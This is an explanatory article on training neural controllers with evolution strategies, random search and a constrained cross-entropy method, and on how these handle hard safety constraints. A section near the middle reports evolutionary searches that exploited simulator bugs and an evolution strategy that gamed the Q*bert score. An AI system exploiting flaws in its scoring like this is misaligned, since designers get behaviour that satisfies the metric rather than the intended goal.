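# Training neural controllers without gradient descent, and what it offers for hard safety constraints

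## Neural controllers, hard constraints and where gradient descent has trouble

A neural controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions, such as joint torques for a walking robot, rotor speeds for a drone, or a push to the left or right for a cart. Engineers usually train one by gradient descent, which changes the network's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that improves a numerical score. Gradient descent scales to very large networks, but a safety requirement such as "never hit the wall" is a condition, and converting it into a score loses some of its meaning. A smaller body of work trains controllers by other means, including random search over the weights, selection among candidates and automatic program writing. These methods are appealing partly because they can use requirements that have no useful gradient. How useful this is depends on exactly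 what goes wrong with gradients.

### The cart and the pole

The cart-pole is a standard control exercise. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the version in Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated control tasks. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a short frictionless track. The controller is a function that takes four numbers at each time step (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and returns a push of fixed force to the left or right. The reinforcement learning literature calls this function a policy. An episode, or run, starts with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart's centre passes 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1, and the return is the sum of these rewards,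 so a perfect episode has a return of 500.

A scenario is everything about an episode that the controller does not choose. In Gymnasium's cart-pole, that means only the four numbers that make up the starting state. On a real track, it would also include every draught and wheel slip, in order. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) therefore defines a scenario as a starting state together with one particular sequence of disturbances. If the scenario is fixed and the controller is deterministic, the episode can unfold in only one way.

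### How gradients train a controller

Backpropagation computes the derivatives that gradient descent uses. A network computes its output layer by layer, and a loss function scores that output, with lower scores for better outputs. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to find, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed. The training program subtracts a small multiple of this derivative from the weight and repeats. This would suffice if an expert had labelled many cart-pole states with the correct push, but usually nobody has. The only feedback is then the return, which arrives after as many as 500 pushes and doesn't identify which push caused a failure.

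Policy gradient methods get a derivative out of the return by making the controller random. The network outputs probabilities, say 0.6 for a push to the right and 0.4 for a push to the left, and the program draws the action from them. After a batch of episodes, it shifts the weights so that actions from high-return episodes become more probable relative to actions from low-return ones. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of course notes, derives the rule from an identity about logarithms. For a controller π with weights θ it comes to

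∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where J is the expected return, τ an episode, R(τ) its return, and aₜ the action taken in state sₜ. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, gives the procedure in code: run the current controller for a batch of episodes, weight the log-probability of each action by the return of its episode, make one backward pass through the network, take one step, and collect fresh episodes. Practical versions replace the return by an "advantage", the amount by which an action beats the controller's average from that state. The expected gradient stays the same and the estimate gets less noisy.

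Model-free policy gradient methods, the kind in general use, do not need an environment that is smooth and differentiable with respect to actions. Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make a common error when they write in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* that policy gradient methods assume such an environment so that gradients can pass through the whole trajectory. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action, and each transition to the next state under the physics. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the action terms contain the controller's weights. The other terms have zero gradient and drop out, as the derivation in OpenAI's chapter shows. Backpropagation therefore runs only through the controller, so the simulator can have collisions, lookup tables or no derivatives at all.

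The confusion probably comes from a different technique, which differentiates through the simulator and so depends heavily on smooth physics. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) found that discontinuities, typically from contact between bodies, bias the gradients that pass through the simulator, while the estimator that relies on sampled returns remains unbiased but often has high variance. A follow-up by Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, calls REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient estimator, "notoriously noisy". So policy gradients may need many samples in a simulator full of contacts, but they still work there. The hard constraint is a better candidate for a reason to abandon gradients.

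### Hard constraints and expected costs

A hard constraint is a condition that must hold at every step of every episode. For the cart, it might be that the position stays between −2.4 and 2.4. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts hard and soft constraints using mobile robots, where a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per trajectory and a hard one forbids any crash into a pedestrian. A strong enough gust will make any controller violate the constraint, so in practice a hard constraint applies to a stated set of starting states and disturbances.

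Gymnasium's reward does not include this constraint. Leaving the track ends the episode, so the controller loses only the reward from the remaining steps. A controller that runs off the track at step 100 in 1% of episodes and is perfect otherwise has a mean return of 496 out of 500.

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has the states, actions, random transitions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a cost for undesirable events and a limit d. The task is to maximise the expected return subject to J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the expected cost summed over an episode, often with later costs discounted. The constraint therefore applies to an average. Suppose that 1 episode in 100 ends in a crash that costs 1,000 and the other 99 cost nothing. The mean cost is 1,000 / 100 = 10, well below 25, a common limit in benchmark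 studies. The controller satisfies that limit even though 1% of its episodes end in a crash.

A constraint on expected cost can express a strict safety requirement if the costs and the limit d are chosen well. If costs are never negative and d is zero, the constraint requires violations to have probability zero. If the cost is 1 for any episode with a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. Getting a learning algorithm to satisfy such a constraint is harder. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that CMDP-based methods often fail to enforce a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state because they limit it only indirectly, through expected cumulative cost.

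Measured cost distributions resemble the invented one. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs over training episodes for a simulated car that must reach a goal. Training with TRPO-Lagrangian, a policy gradient method with an expected-cost limit, gave a mean cost of 16.65, but a tenth of the episodes had costs of about 51 or more, and the worst hundredth had costs of about 64 or more. Unconstrained training had a mean of 19.88 and almost the same tail. The paper's method, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the controller observes, cut the mean to 0.22, with a 99% quantile of zero. That quantile means at most 1 episode in 100 had any cost, so the episodes that did must have averaged about 22 or more.

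### What stands in the way

Suppose the training score includes the hard constraint directly, as 1 if the cart ever leaves the track and 0 if it does not. For a controller without randomness in a fixed scenario, changing one weight by a millionth almost never changes this value. As a function of the weights, the constraint is a set of flat plateaus with cliffs between them, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere and does not exist at the cliffs. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives a small program with this problem. A network computes y from an input x between −5 and 5. If y is at most 1, the program sets z to x + 10; otherwise it sets z to x − 5. Safety requires z ≤ 1, so only the second branch is safe. Within each branch z depends only on x, so the derivative of z with respect to the network's weights is zero, and gradient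 descent cannot use it to push y above 1.

DIFFAI, a method that turns a network verifier into a differentiable training loss, fails on this program. Yang and Chaudhuri instead sample the branches at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the weights, and apply a generalised policy gradient. They compared their method with an extended DIFFAI on five kinds of small test program and three network sizes. Both methods succeeded fully on one kind. On the other twelve combinations, the new method's provably safe portion was between 0.70 and 1.0, while the extended DIFFAI's was zero in all but one. Gradient methods can therefore handle a yes-or-no constraint once it has been smoothed, and adding noise to the weights, as evolution strategies do, is another way to smooth it.

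A simpler approach is to maximise return minus λ times cost, where λ is a fixed weight. This weight sets how much safety counts relative to reward, and nobody knows the right value in advance. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried five fixed weights on a simulated drone, training from recorded data. Under the tightest of three cost limits, the five controllers incurred 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0.00 and 0.00 times the permitted cost, so none landed just inside the limit. The paper describes this pattern as either ignoring the constraint or over-penalising and giving up reward.

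Lagrangian methods let the program adjust λ during training. After each batch the standard rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

with a small step size η. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation: it rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls when the controller has become cautious. The price reacts late, however. It accumulates past excess, so when the cost finally comes down to the limit, λ is still high and pushes the controller into excessive caution. Then λ drains away and the violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this as the behaviour of an integral controller, the part of a thermostat-like regulator that responds only to accumulated error. They added terms for the current error and its rate of change, which gives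 a PID controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the same cycle of too little penalty followed by severe overshoot.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive measurements. A March 2026 revision extended it to eight simulated tasks and 2,480 training runs. Four tasks involve navigation and four involve legged robots with a speed limit. For each task, the group trained with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and then with automatic updates at two cost limits, using ten random seeds for each setting. The best fixed λ depended on the task and the cost limit. Four of the sixteen average costs under the ordinary update rule exceeded the limit, and none of the three methods complied on one navigation task with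 a limit of 25. Even when the average cost was within the limit, costs varied widely between seeds. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the two automatic rules averaged costs of 22.26 and 16.76 against a limit of 25, but the spreads across seeds were 15.09 and 28.28, so individual runs could well exceed the limit.

The automatic updates also matched or beat the return of the best fixed λ in the study's original four tasks. Spoor and colleagues observe that Lagrangian methods are "not strict constraint enforcers by design". They found the PID version sensitive to its settings and not consistently better than ordinary updates. *Saute RL* likewise reports no significant difference between the two after considerable tuning. These findings temper the more favourable results that Stooke and colleagues reported.

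Fixing the oscillation would leave a deeper problem. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also states the standard rule, which updates the multiplier only by comparing the mean episodic cost with the limit. For the controller that crashes in 1% of its episodes, the mean is 10 and the limit is 25, so each update lowers the multiplier, and with it the penalty for crashing, by 15η. A gradient-free search with the same multiplier would do the same.

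Rare failures are also hard to find. If a controller leaves the track once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no failure about 90% of the time, and a gradient estimated from such a batch carries no information about the failure. It takes roughly 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Yang and Chaudhuri acknowledge that sampling in their own method will probably miss an unsafe path of near-zero probability, which makes the estimated safety loss too low. This problem, too, affects any method that learns from random episodes, with or without gradients, unless it deliberately searches for failures.

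A verifier, a program that checks a finished candidate, does this search. The one Curcio and colleagues use returns a list of counterexamples (scenarios in which the controller fails), which is empty if it finds none. Neither result has a derivative with respect to the weights, and a counterexample doesn't show which weights to change or in which direction. The trainer can add the scenario to the training set and try again. A training method that needs only scores suits this loop well, but gradient training can also use it, or avoid the problem by building a constraint into the network.

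### Four kinds of assurance

A safety guarantee has to specify whether it covers training, deployment or both. Curcio and colleagues use "safe exploration" to mean that no violations occur while the controller is being learned, and "safe deployment" to mean that the finished controller commits none. They note that safe exploration is unnecessary in a simulator, because a simulated cart can crash a million times without damage. A robot that learns on its own hardware needs both kinds of safety.

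The weakest assurance is a test result, which gives the number of episodes run and the number in which the controller violated the constraint. Nearly all the figures above are test results. They describe only the tested episodes, and any claim beyond those needs further argument.

A statistical certificate supplies that argument. It shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that a randomly drawn scenario leads to a violation with probability at most ε. In the simplest case, 299 independent episodes without a violation are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, because a controller that fails more than 1% of the time would pass all of them with probability below 0.05. The engineer must finalize the controller before drawing the scenarios, and the scenarios must come from the same distribution as those the controller will face in use. Testing one candidate after another on the same 299 episodes until one passes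 invalidates the calculation. Because ε never reaches 0, the certificate can limit how often a hard constraint is violated but can't establish that the constraint always holds.

High-probability safety during training means that, with a stated probability, no experiment on the physical system breaks the constraint. This requires an assumption about how much performance can change between similar controller settings, because the method must predict whether an untried setting is safe before running it. Curcio and colleagues note that Gaussian process methods, which predict performance together with its uncertainty, can give rigorous guarantees of this kind, but only for tuning a few parameters and with a lot of computation.

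Proof gives the strongest guarantee of safety. It covers, without exception, every starting state in a given set and every disturbance within given bounds. It can apply to training as well as deployment, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses its title for methods that achieve both. A proof requires a mathematical model of the system, and it holds for the real machine only to the extent that the model is accurate. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists accurate models and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour among the requirements, and considers them worth meeting where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions between cars or voltage limits in a power grid. For most other purposes, it suggests soft penalties during training and a hard filter on the controller's actions during deployment.

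## Evolution strategies and random search on simulated walkers

An evolution strategy trains a controller by adding random noise to all of its weights, scoring the noisy copies on whole episodes, and moving the weights towards the copies that scored better. The technique dates from the early 1970s at the latest. It regained popularity when Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train neural networks that walked in simulation about as well as networks trained with policy gradients. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the search and trained competitive walkers without a neural network. Neither group tried to enforce a safety constraint. Later researchers added constraints and certificates to the same kind of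 search, and their methods share its strengths and drawbacks.

### One update

Consider a cart-pole controller with four weights, one for each sensor reading. It pushes right if the weighted sum of the readings is positive and left otherwise. One update of the weights θ goes as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector ε, with one random number per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
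2. Run one episode with the weights θ + σε and another with θ − σε, where σ sets the size of the noise.
3. Subtract the second return from the first and multiply ε by the difference.
4. Do this for m noise vectors, average the results, and move θ a small distance along the average.

With F for the return and α for the step size, this comes to

θ ← θ + (α / 2mσ) · Σᵢ [F(θ + σεᵢ) − F(θ − σεᵢ)] εᵢ

Suppose σ is 0.1, α is 0.001, and a single noise vector is (0.4, −1.1, 0.7, 0.2). The plus copy balances the pole for 180 steps and the minus copy for 120. The difference of 60 gives a multiplier of 0.3, so the weights move by (0.12, −0.33, 0.21, 0.06). If the minus copy had lasted 60 steps longer than the plus copy, the weights would have moved equally far in the opposite direction. If both copies had lasted the full 500 steps, the weights would not have moved. This last case is why the method uses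 pairs. Without them, a copy with a return of 500 would move the weights strongly towards its own noise even if every other copy did just as well, and such moves cancel only on average.

Salimans and colleagues also replace the returns with ranks. Four copies with returns of 10, 12, 15 and 5,000 might receive scores of −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5, so one unusually high return can't dominate the step. Ranking also limits the effect of a penalty. Once the penalty for crashing is large enough to put every crashing copy at the bottom of the ranking, increasing it further changes nothing.

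The copies don't depend on one another, so many processors can run them at once. Salimans and colleagues give every processor the random seeds of all the others. A seed is the starting value of the deterministic formula that generates a computer's random numbers, so each processor can regenerate the others' noise vectors, which are as long as the list of weights, instead of receiving them. It needs only one number from each of the others, the return. Policy gradient methods have to exchange whole gradients, which may contain millions of numbers.

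### The gradient of a smoothed score

This procedure uses no backpropagation, but it does estimate a gradient. The gradient belongs to a smoothed version of the return, the average over all noisy copies:

J_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

To differentiate this average, think of the noisy weights as a random point x drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ. The average is then an integral of F(x) times the density of x. Only the density contains θ, so the derivative acts on the density and F needs no derivative at all. The identity about logarithms that yields the policy gradient applies here too, and the logarithm of a normal density has the simple derivative ε/σ. The result is

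∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) ε]

Because ε and −ε are equally likely, averaging the two versions of this formula gives the paired update. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a blog post that accompanied the paper, describes the method as a policy gradient in which the "action" is an entire set of weights. The usual label "gradient-free" means that the method doesn't use backpropagation.

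Smoothing gives a yes-or-no constraint a usable slope. Suppose a controller has a single weight w and receives a penalty of 1 if w exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. At w = 0.8 the slope of the penalty is zero. With added noise of σ = 0.2, a copy exceeds the limit if its random number is greater than 1. This happens with probability 0.159, which is also the expected penalty. Its slope is the normal density at 1 (0.242) divided by 0.2, or about 1.21. The smoothed penalty therefore falls as w decreases, and the search moves w away from the limit.

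The effect fades quickly with distance from the edge. At w = 0.8, about a third of the pairs have one copy on each side of the edge. At w = 0.2, the edge is four noise widths away and only about 1 pair in 16,000 straddles it. The smoothed cost is averaged over perturbed copies of the controller, so at w = 0.8 it is 0.159 even though the unperturbed controller never incurs the cost. Reducing it below 0.01 would require lowering w to about 0.53. A search that keeps this cost low therefore leaves a safety margin in the weights, but the size of the margin depends on the noise setting and is a poor guide to how close the cart comes to the end of the track.

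### The price of many weights

Each pair of episodes measures the slope along a single random direction. With N directions and d weights, the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one is roughly

√(N / (N + d))

provided that the return is nearly linear over the range of the noise and the episodes add no randomness of their own. With 100 directions and 1,000 weights the cosine is about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees, and the estimate has cost 200 episodes. That is still about ten times better than a single random direction. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 4,300 directions, or some 8,500 episodes for one update.

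Salimans and colleagues acknowledge that, for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps should in theory grow in proportion to the number of weights. They argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of weights. Their example is a linear model in which every input appears twice. This doubles the number of weights, but the extra ones only duplicate existing effects, so the problem is no harder. The search behaves identically if one halves the learning rate and the variance of the noise. (The paper says to halve the noise's standard deviation, which doesn't give an exact match.) In this model, half of the error in the estimated gradient lies in directions that don't affect the output, so the cosine between the estimated and true gradients understates how useful the estimate is. On Atari games, the team got slightly better results with a larger network than with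 a smaller one.

A policy gradient estimate sums a random term for every action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of time steps in an episode. An evolution strategy draws its noise once per episode, so its variance does not depend on the number of steps. This comparison assumes that the return depends only weakly on any single action. Practical policy gradient methods also reduce the variance by discounting later rewards or predicting them with a second network, though this can bias the estimate.

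Evolution strategies are a poor substitute for backpropagation when it can compute the exact gradient. In a preliminary test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, OpenAI found them as much as 1,000 times slower. They are competitive in control because policy gradient methods also have to estimate the gradient from sampled episodes.

### A humanoid in ten minutes

The walkers run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. The controller reads the joints' positions and velocities and sets their torques, and it receives reward mainly for moving forward. Salimans and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the controller. Both methods trained the same network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on six tasks with six random seeds. For the hopping and swimming tasks, the evolution strategy needed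 each torque restricted to ten possible values, because continuous torques varied too little when the method added noise to the network's weights.

The evolution strategy eventually matched the performance that TRPO reached after 5 million time steps. It needed 0.30 times as many steps as TRPO on the swimmer and 0.58 times as many on the half-cheetah. On the harder balancing tasks it needed more steps than TRPO, 6.94 times as many on the hopper and 7.88 times as many on the two-legged Walker2d.

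The advantage of evolution strategies was in elapsed time. Training the humanoid, a simulated body with arms and legs, to a score of 6,000 took about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. Eighty times as many cores made training about 66 times faster, close to the linear speed-up claimed in the paper. In its blog post, OpenAI compares the 10 minutes with about 10 hours on 32 cores for A3C, a policy gradient method with parallel workers. Total processor time differed much less, at 240 core-hours for evolution strategies and 320 for A3C. OpenAI says A3C is hard to spread over more machines because of the amount of communication it needs, but concedes that better engineering might speed it up.

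The trained humanoids also moved in more varied ways. Some walked sideways or backwards, which the team never saw with TRPO. This variety can be a drawback for a designer who wants a predictable machine, because the score doesn't distinguish a normal gait from a bizarre one.

### Random search with linear controllers

Mania and colleagues wanted the simplest method that could solve these tasks. They started from basic random search, which they describe as at least 50 years old. It is the paired update above without ranks or other refinements. Their controllers are linear, so the action is a matrix of weights times the sensor readings, with no hidden layers.

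Augmented random search (ARS) makes three changes to basic random search. The first divides each step by the standard deviation of the returns collected for it. Without this, steps by iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start, because the spread of returns grew during training as some noisy copies of a good humanoid controller walked far while others fell early. The second change rescales each sensor reading by its running mean and standard deviation, so that the same noise has a comparable effect on every input. Without the rescaling, the humanoid never learned to walk. Finally, the search can discard the directions in which neither copy did well and compute the step from the rest.

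The table gives the number of training episodes needed to reach a set score, averaged over three seeds. The ARS figures are for the version with all three changes. The natural gradient, a policy gradient method, also trained a linear controller, while TRPO trained a neural network.

| Task | ARS, linear | Natural gradient, linear | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
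| Hopper | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

These figures make ARS look somewhat better than it is, because Mania and colleagues chose its settings on the same three seeds and did not count the episodes used for tuning. They criticize both their own results and the field's on these grounds. They then ran the chosen settings on 100 new seeds. About 70% of the runs produced a successful controller on each task except Walker2d, where only 20% did. In some of the slower runs, the humanoid hopped on one leg or moved in a swirl.

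Training the humanoid took a median of 21 minutes on 48 cores, or about 17 core-hours. The claimed saving in computation over Salimans and colleagues is at least 15-fold, but the paper's own timings give 12-fold to 20-fold, depending on which machines are compared. Much of the saving presumably comes from the controllers, since multiplying by one matrix takes little computation.

*Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* tested the same idea with three older evolution strategies and three gradient methods, using five seeds for each combination. The evolution strategies solved the cart-pole almost immediately with a linear controller and beat the gradient methods on the swimmer. On the half-cheetah, they outperformed PPO, a widely used successor to TRPO, but did worse than SAC, another gradient method. The comparison allowed the evolution strategies up to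 ten times as many time steps. The paper concludes that gradient methods need much larger networks to succeed. That may hold for the three it tested, but the natural-gradient column above shows that a gradient method trained linear controllers on every walking task.

The success of linear controllers at walking reflects how easy the benchmarks are as much as how well the search works. Mania and colleagues therefore added a problem with a known optimal solution, in which the method must keep a slightly unstable linear system near zero while minimizing a cost function, without being given the system's dynamics. ARS found nearly optimal controllers, but estimating the dynamics from data and computing a controller from the estimate took orders of magnitude fewer samples. An engineer who can fit a model, which a safety proof would require anyway, therefore has an option that needs far fewer samples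 than random search.

### Evolution strategies in recent controller studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply the 2017 method to larger networks and harder tasks, and compare it with newer gradient methods. Martínez and colleagues found it about 20 times slower than PPO on the half-cheetah, but its results varied much less between seeds. In their runs, PPO failed to learn on the hopper and Walker2d, while the evolution strategy solved the hopper and made partial progress on Walker2d. PPO probably failed because of the settings in those runs, since Mania and colleagues quote respectable PPO scores on both tasks after a million time steps. On the video game Breakout, with images as input, the evolution strategy stalled at a mean reward near 1.5, while a gradient method reached about 30. PPO did not learn faster on the walkers when it started from weights trained by the evolution strategy.

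The reverse order has worked better. In *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025) trained controllers for a simulated robot arm with PPO, then refined them with an evolution strategy. The tasks were lifting a cube, opening a drawer, and inserting a peg into a hole with about a tenth of a millimetre of clearance. Every method used the same total number of simulation steps and nine seeds per task. PPO alone had a typical success rate of 67.2%. Refinement raised this to 73.7% with normally distributed noise and to 85.0% with noise from a triangular distribution, which has a hard maximum. The paper reports the larger gain as 26.5%, a relative figure equal to 17.8 percentage points. On the drawer task, the spread between seeds fell from 31.4 points to 1.9.

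Hirschowitz and Ramos attribute the gain to the hard limit on the noise, which keeps every copy close to a controller that already works. They acknowledge tuning the settings for the triangular noise. As they define it, this noise also has a standard deviation only about 0.41 times that of normal noise at the same setting, so smaller noise could account for some of the gain. Limiting the change in each weight does not put a known limit on the change in the arm's movements. They call the initial controller "safe", but they measure success at the task rather than safety.

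Lorenc and Neruda (2025), in *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, used the method to train a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. It had 825,098 weights, about five times as many as the ordinary network they used for comparison. With 300 processors working in parallel, the transformer typically reached a return of about 8,400 on the humanoid, though one of the ten runs made no significant progress. They used four times as many noisy copies per update for the transformer as for the smaller network, and when they halved that number, most runs failed. The dimension argument predicts that larger networks need more copies, but it doesn't predict such an abrupt failure.

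They also tried starting from a transformer that had learned to imitate another controller by gradient descent. At the usual noise level it lost its skill at once, and training effectively restarted from scratch. With much smaller noise it got worse for a few iterations before improving. Their explanation is that gradient training searches for a single set of weights that works, whereas an evolution strategy favours weights that still work when changed slightly. If so, its controllers should tolerate small errors in the weights, such as rounding on cheap hardware. That would be useful in a deployed machine, but it would not by itself mean that the controllers can handle a gust or an unfamiliar starting state.

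### No constraint, and a faulty simulator

None of these walking and arm-control experiments imposed a hard constraint. The closest thing to one was the survival bonus in several walking tasks. The humanoid gets 5 points for every time step it hasn't fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. A humanoid that toppled forward at the end would score more than one that stood still throughout. Mania and colleagues found that the bonus led their search to controllers that stood still, so they removed it during training and restored it for the final scores. Without the bonus, a fall forfeited only the reward from the remaining steps, as leaving the track does in the cart-pole task.

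The noisy copies would also be a problem on a physical robot. In the humanoid runs, the spread of returns grew because some copies of good controllers fell early, so the search kept causing falls long after it had found a controller that could walk. Salimans and colleagues' method has no mechanism for preventing these falls. Methods such as SMC-ES, which adds a statistical safety certificate to an evolution strategy, confine the failures to a simulator, which must then be accurate.

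*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches with unexpected results, several of which exploited simulator errors. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator calculated motion in crude time steps, and some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the accumulated errors propelled them through the water at impossible speeds. Nick Cheney evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search produced tiny bodies that sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them upwards, which gave them free energy and sent them vibrating across the floor. In the video game *NERO*, robots that were supposed to learn to walk around walls developed a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and took them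 up the walls.

A plain evolution strategy did something similar on the Atari game *Q\*bert*. It found a sequence of moves that kept the game from advancing to the next level while points accumulated, and raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues selected their cases from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the collection can't show how often this happens. Policy gradient methods are also prone to this problem because they maximise the same simulated score.

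The case closest to a safety constraint is Robert Feldt's 1997 work on landing aircraft on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and software brakes it by controlling the pressure on two drums. Feldt scored each candidate program partly by the mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. The search produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs were applying forces so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, which the simulator recorded as no stress. A statistical certificate based on that simulator would have contained the same error, however many landings it included.

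## The constrained cross-entropy method: ranking candidates by violations first

An evolution strategy that ranks its noisy copies uses only their order, so a designer can build a safety requirement into the ranking instead of subtracting a penalty from the return. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the cross-entropy method, a close relative of the evolution strategy. Their rule ranks candidate controllers by how much they violate the constraint until enough of them satisfy it, and by return after that, so it needs no penalty weight. They put the constraint first because a suboptimal return is usually acceptable, whereas even a small violation of a safety limit can have serious consequences.

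### Sampling, selecting and refitting

The plain cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over the controller's weights, typically a normal distribution with its own mean and spread for each weight. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of candidates from the distribution and run each one for some episodes.
2. Keep the fraction ρ of candidates with the highest average return.
3. Refit the distribution to these survivors.

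Refitting a normal distribution means setting its mean and standard deviation to those of the survivors. If three survivors have values of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 for some weight, that weight's new mean is 0.9 and its new standard deviation is about 0.24. The spread shrinks as the survivors become more alike, whereas Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy keeps its noise at a fixed size.

Wen and Topcu change the third step in two ways. They weight each survivor by its return, so returns of 430, 390 and 350 would give a new mean of 0.92. They also move the distribution only part of the way towards the new fit, which limits the effect of one unusual batch.

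### Cost first, then return

A controller is feasible if its expected cost is at most the limit d. The constrained method estimates every candidate's return and cost. If there are fewer feasible candidates than the number it needs to keep, it keeps the candidates with the lowest cost. Otherwise it keeps the feasible candidates with the highest return.

Suppose ten cart-pole controllers have each run for 100 episodes, and ρ is 0.3, so the method keeps three. An episode has a cost of 1 if the cart leaves the track and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.05. The last three columns of the table give the return minus λ times the cost for three values of the penalty weight λ.

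| Controller | Return | Cost | λ = 200 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 0.30 | 420 | 180 | −120 |
| 2 | 470 | 0.12 | 446 | 350 | 230 |
| 3 | 450 | 0.20 | 410 | 250 | 50 |
| 4 | 430 | 0.04 | 422 | 390 | 350 |
| 5 | 410 | 0.08 | 394 | 330 | 250 |
| 6 | 390 | 0.02 | 386 | 370 | 350 |
| 7 | 350 | 0.05 | 340 | 300 | 250 |
| 8 | 300 | 0.00 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 9 | 240 | 0.10 | 220 | 140 | 40 |
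| 10 | 150 | 0.01 | 148 | 140 | 130 |

Controllers 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 are feasible, so the rule ranks these five by return and keeps 4, 6 and 7. The penalty score with λ = 200 keeps 1, 2 and 4, two of which exceed the limit. With λ = 1,000 it keeps 2, 4 and 6, although controller 2 leaves the track in 12% of its episodes. With λ = 2,000 it keeps 4, 6 and 8, although controller 7 is also feasible and has a higher return than 8. No value of λ selects 4, 6 and 7, because controller 7 scores higher than controller 8 only if λ is below 1,000, and higher than controller 2 only if λ is above about 1,714.

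If the limit were 0.01, only controllers 8 and 10 would be feasible. The rule would then keep controllers 6, 8 and 10, which have the lowest cost, even though controller 10 has the lowest return in the batch. Wen and Topcu mention earlier motion planners that discarded every sampled path that broke a constraint. That approach leaves no samples to refit to when no candidate is feasible.

A penalty on only the part of the cost above 0.05 would have matched the rule, since any λ above 2,000 would then select controllers 4, 6 and 7. In general, the rule picks the same survivors as an extremely large penalty on the excess cost. The book chapter *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* concludes more broadly that applying different penalty methods is equivalent to using different selection schemes. Selection, like the ranking in Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy, depends only on the order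 of the candidates, so an enormous penalty doesn't make the steps enormous, as it would in a gradient method.

The rule compares estimated costs with the limit and adds no margin for estimation error. A controller that leaves the track in 8% of episodes has about an 18% chance of leaving it in 5 or fewer of 100 episodes, and the rule will then treat it as feasible.

### What the convergence theorem covers

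Wen and Topcu prove that, over infinitely many rounds, the distribution follows the path of a differential equation. The equation describes an idealised search with exact averages and infinitely small steps, which tries to increase

L = E[G · 1{H ≤ q}] if q > d

L = E[U · 1{U ≥ u}] if q ≤ d

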